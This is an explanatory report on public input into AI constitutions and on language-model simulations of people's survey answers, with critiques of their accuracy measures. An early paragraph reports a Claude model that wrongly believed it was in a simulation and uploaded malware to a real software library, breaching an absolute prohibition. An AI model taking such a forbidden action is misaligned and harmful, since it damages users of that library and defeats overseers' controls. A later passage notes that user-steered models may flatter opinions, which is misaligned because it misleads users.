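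Frazier's council would select constitutions rather than write them, choosing among candidates from AI companies, research organisations, and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. Members would not have to draft technical rules, but the process would have the main weakness of a closed question, because an idea that no candidate included could not win. Using contracts also avoids directly ordering companies what to write. Frazier's *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) warns that regulating the contents of such documents raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

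A model might not follow even a binding constitution. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow its constitution. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and uploaded malware to a real public software library. Harvard Gazette describes this as arguably a breach of one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. A council with power over the text would therefore also need tests of whether models follow it, which the 2023 experiment lacked.

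## Predicting people's answers instead of asking them

Public votes and interviews take people a lot of time. A developer could save most of that time by learning a little about each person and having a language model predict the rest of their answers. The developer can then ask the model another thousand questions with little extra effort.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

The main test of this idea is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering subjects from people's life stories to their views on policing, and added its own follow-up questions. The researchers then built an "agent" for each participant by putting the interview transcript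 into a prompt and telling GPT-4o to imitate that person.

The people and their agents completed the same tasks:

- 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour
- a 44-item personality test
- five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else
- five published social science experiments

Two weeks later, the people did everything again except the interview. People don't always repeat their answers, so Park and colleagues scored each agent relative to the person's own consistency:

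normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later

On the General Social Survey, agents matched 68.85% of people's answers, while people matched 81.25% of their own when they retook the survey. The headline result of 0.85 is the first figure divided by the second. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure.

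### What the 85% conceals

The 85% figure is not the share of answers the agents got right. It also doesn't measure how much they captured of what makes a person different from others, because many survey questions have one popular answer and an agent can do well without any information about the person.

A 2026 revision of the study lets us calculate how much this matters. Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, after dropping 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They also reported how often guessing the most common answer was right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first.

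| Basis of the prediction | Raw agreement | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows only the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. By this measure, a two-hour interview gets an agent 50% of the way from that baseline to a person's own consistency. This is a real achievement, and far better than demographic facts allow, but it is much less impressive than 87% suggests.

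Dividing an agent's accuracy by people's consistency also gives agents credit for predicting answers that mean little. If everyone answers a two-option question by flipping a coin, people match their earlier answer half the time. Any agent is also right half the time, so its normalised accuracy is 100%, although nobody has a view to predict. The score can also exceed 100%. If each person answers at random with a 75% chance of picking A, people repeat their answer 62.5% of the time, but an agent that always predicts A is right 75% of the time and scores 120%.

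The original 2024 study concluded that interviews inform a model better than surveys do, because agents built from people's other survey and game answers scored only 0.76. In the 2026 revision, interviews and surveys did equally well, but both the model and the test had changed. The 2024 test withheld from the survey agents all answers in the same category as the question, while the 2026 test withheld only the answers they had to predict, so they could use answers to closely related questions.

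The interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript reduced agreement only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and ran the first analyses before founding the company, but the revision came afterwards.

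### Digital twins on familiar and new questions

Researchers also call a model of a specific person a digital twin. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans from survey answers instead of interviews. Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers held back the answers to 16 classic experiments and a pricing study, and had the twins predict them.

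The twins scored 72%, and people scored 82% when they answered the same questions again. Dividing the first score by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 88%. But random guessing scored 59%, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the twins were only a little over halfway between random guessing and people's own consistency. The study did not test whether a model given only demographic facts would have done as well.

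Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 predicted the participants' answers, given different amounts of personal information about them.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
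|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy but improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen with an example of two people from similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. A full twin might predict 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still off by one point for each person.

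The twins did not predict averages reliably either. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. According to Peng and colleagues, that is roughly the error to expect from asking just ten people.

These results look much worse than those from the interview agents. Part of the reason may be that Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the twin study, although models newer than GPT-4.1, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the twins. The questions also differed, since the General Social Survey asks about background and attitudes that come up naturally in an interview about someone's life, while many of the 19 studies used new material. The twin data are public, so researchers could run Opus 5.5 on the same 164 outcomes to find out which explanation matters more.

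### GPT-5.4 and the choice between two lives

For some questions, it is enough to know what the typical person prefers. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied details such as household income, hardship at work and age at death, so they could estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life. They ran the model before anyone had published the survey's results, so it could not have learned them in training.

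Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4, when it reasoned before answering, agreed with a person about 68% of the time, so it predicted people's choices better than another respondent did. Respondents who saw a pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time. Normalised by that rate, the model's accuracy would be just over 90%, even though it had no information about the individual, and a randomly chosen stranger's would be just over 80%.

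Abdel Haq and colleagues explain this with a statistical model that separates carelessness from real disagreement. According to the model, respondents behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time. With that noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred one life and 20% the other. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 with reasoning picked the majority's choice in 92% of pairs. An AI model that always picks the majority's choice will score well on average but will be wrong about the same kind of people whenever they are in the minority.

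The model was less accurate about the size of the trade-offs. When it answered without reasoning, its answers implied values for longevity and for avoiding hardship at work that were within 50% of the human estimates. For example, if people valued some extra years of life at $10,000 of annual income, the model's figure would be between $5,000 and $15,000. With reasoning, those values were off by 50% to 150%, even though the model predicted individual choices better. Developers may therefore need one setting to predict which option most people prefer and another to estimate how strongly they prefer it.

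Telling the model about each respondent's age, gender and family, and their attitudes to money, work and risk, did not meaningfully improve the results.

### VISTA: a profile from a few survey answers

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, try to predict individual differences with far fewer questions. Their system has three parts:

1. One network turns a person's survey answers into a profile of 32 numbers, along with an estimate of how uncertain each number is.
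2. A second network turns the profile into a small adjustment to the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3 8B. This steers the model towards the answers the person would give, without retraining it.
3. The system asks the question that it expects to reveal the most about the person's other answers. It stops once no remaining question offers more than a set fraction of what the first one did.

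Xu and colleagues tested the system on American and British answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, immigration and trust. The system stopped after 6% of the questionnaire but achieved 94% of the improvement from using all of a person's available answers. With all those answers, steering was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than putting them in the prompt.

But steering and prompting performed about equally well on statements that divided people. The researchers gave the prompt to a small model released in 2024, and a current model might make better use of it. They also split every rating scale in the middle, so mild and passionate supporters count the same.

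A model that answers as a user would may also not be the assistant that user wants. Someone who opposes immigration may want an accurate summary of its economic effects, but a model steered towards their opinions could give them one that flatters those opinions. VISTA's profile could help a system recognise which considerations matter to someone, but predicting survey answers doesn't test whether it does.

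### Agentic-Priors: a guess that real choices can correct

A prediction does less harm if the system abandons it when the user behaves differently. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to guess a new user's trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. The system turns the guess into a prior, a starting belief with some uncertainty, and updates it each time the user makes a choice.

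In a simplified example with invented numbers, a traveller values an hour at either 30 francs or 10, and the language model predicts that 30 is more likely. The traveller then twice refuses to pay 20 francs to save an hour. Someone who values an hour at 30 francs would refuse that offer 20% of the time, and someone who values it at 10 would refuse 80% of the time.

| Starting belief that the value is 30 | After one refusal | After two refusals |
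|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 99% | 96% | 86% |

Two choices are enough to correct the moderate belief but hardly change the confident one. Language models tend to be too confident, as in the second row. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range around each of a model's guesses, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold, so they set the uncertainty themselves instead.

On seven datasets of choices about things like transport, cars and credit cards, the guesses made the first predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than starting with no information. The researchers calculated that a developer would have to survey between six and 40 people to get an equally good starting point, as judged by a measure that penalises confident mistakes. Judged by plain accuracy, the number was at most about six for all but one dataset.

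A survey of 40 people is cheap, so the method is most useful when there is no time to run one. On most datasets, predictions for a generic user also did almost as well as predictions based on facts about the individual. As with the life stories, the language model mostly supplied information about what people typically want.

### Four known failures

Simulated people usually vary too little. In the twin study, the twins' answers varied less than people's real answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. This can hide the views of a large minority. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of people refused, compared with 4% of their twins. Richer data helps. Simulated General Social Survey answers had 70% of the real spread when they were based on demographic facts, and 87% when they were based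 on interviews and surveys.

Simulated answers can also vary too much, so developers can't fix them just by widening their spread. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, simulated 29 real tests in which 2,073 people chose between designs for apps, websites and other products. People often had a clear favourite, while the simulated votes were more evenly divided.

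A second failure is that simulated people's answers are too agreeable. The twins' answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they represented. Their answers also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. This is a particular problem for surveys about AI, because a developer who polled twins would overestimate approval of its technology.

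Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In the revised interview study, combining interviews and surveys reduced the accuracy gap between education levels from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7. But only 2.3% of that sample, about 24 people, had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. That is too few people to show that the agents work for this group. Agents based on interviews alone had a larger accuracy gap between racial groups than agents based on demographic facts, although the 2024 version of the study had reported that interviews reduced this gap.

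Finally, twins that predict people's answers to old questions may not do so for new ones. Many people stick with whatever option is already selected, and the twins reproduced this effect in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the well-known result.

Training a simulator on surveys does not remove the problem. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator trained on European surveys. The simulator was about as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 on the kinds of opinion surveys it had trained on, but its error on new questions was about 40% larger than Claude's.

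### Piloting, filling gaps and replacing respondents

How much these failures matter depends on what the predictions are for. The least risky use is piloting, in which researchers test questions on simulated people before asking real ones. A simulation that exposes a confusing question is useful even if its answers are wrong. To justify this use, researchers need to show that simulated pilots find the same faults as human pilots and don't cause researchers to discard good questions.

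Abdel Haq and colleagues also suggest using simulations to estimate how large an effect a study is likely to find. The interview study is a reason not to, because even with interviews and surveys, simulated effects in the five experiments were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who trusted the simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the people required.

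Teams can also make the wrong final choice if they base it on a pilot. In the design tests, GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as real people in 53% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. Kuric and colleagues work with UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such tests with real people, so their commercial interest is the opposite of Simile's.

A second use is to fill gaps in real data, as Meta did when it predicted survey answers for videos that users had not rated. Here researchers can measure the error by putting the question to a random sample and comparing their answers with the predictions:

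corrected estimate = real average in the sample + (predicted average for everyone − predicted average in the sample)

Suppose the model predicts 70% support across all users and 68% in the sample, but 58% of the sample agree. The model overestimated support in the sample by 10 points, so the corrected estimate for all users is 60%. The correction works even if the model is biased, as long as the sample is random and the people in it answer. Researchers would have to repeat this comparison for any group they want to report separately.

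The correction makes predictions safer to use, but weak predictions still save few respondents. With the best possible weighting, predictions reduce the number of real respondents needed by a fraction of about *r*², where *r* is the correlation between predicted and real answers. The reduction is 4% at the twins' average correlation of 0.2, and would be about half at a correlation of 0.7.

Replacing respondents altogether requires much more evidence. The simulation would have to match real answers to new questions, for every group of interest and for the quantity the researchers want to report, such as an average or a difference between groups. It would also need regular checks against real answers, because opinions and models both change, so researchers could survey fewer people but would still need to survey some. Park and colleagues write that their findings do not establish that simulated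 observations can or should replace human ones.

Even if a simulated vote predicted the result accurately, it would not be enough for decisions that are supposed to belong to the public, because the public would not have taken part. Participants in Anthropic's constitution project proposed rules that the company had not thought of, and could vote against ones they disliked.

### Checking survey predictions against surveys

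Most of these studies build a model from some of what people say and test whether it predicts other things they say. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, therefore treats the 85% figure as strong evidence of a narrow kind of likeness, the match between recorded answers.

Judging simulated answers by how closely they match people's survey answers is circular if the goal is to learn what people intend, because it assumes the survey already measures that. A perfect simulation of PRISM's participants would reproduce their slider ratings, but it would reveal no more than those ratings did about when someone wants a short answer. If a confusing question distorts people's answers, a better model will reproduce the distortion more faithfully.

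The test can also count a sensible answer as a failure. When Toubia and colleagues included a version of the Allais problem, the twins all chose the safer option instead of showing the human pattern, so the researchers recorded a failed replication. But many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment corrected their choices when they saw that they had broken a rule they wanted to follow. Some twins may therefore have given the answer their human counterpart would stand by, while others may have missed a real dislike of regret. We can't tell which from the recorded answers.

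Checking predictions against behaviour with real consequences partly avoids this circularity. One of the seven datasets for Agentic-Priors records actual journeys in London. The interview study used five economic games, in which agents predicted how much money people would keep, share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents built from two-hour interviews about people's lives were off by an average of 0.28, and adding surveys did not help. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave the same error, so the interviews did not improve the predictions. People's own choices were fairly consistent, differing by only 0.21 between sessions two weeks apart.
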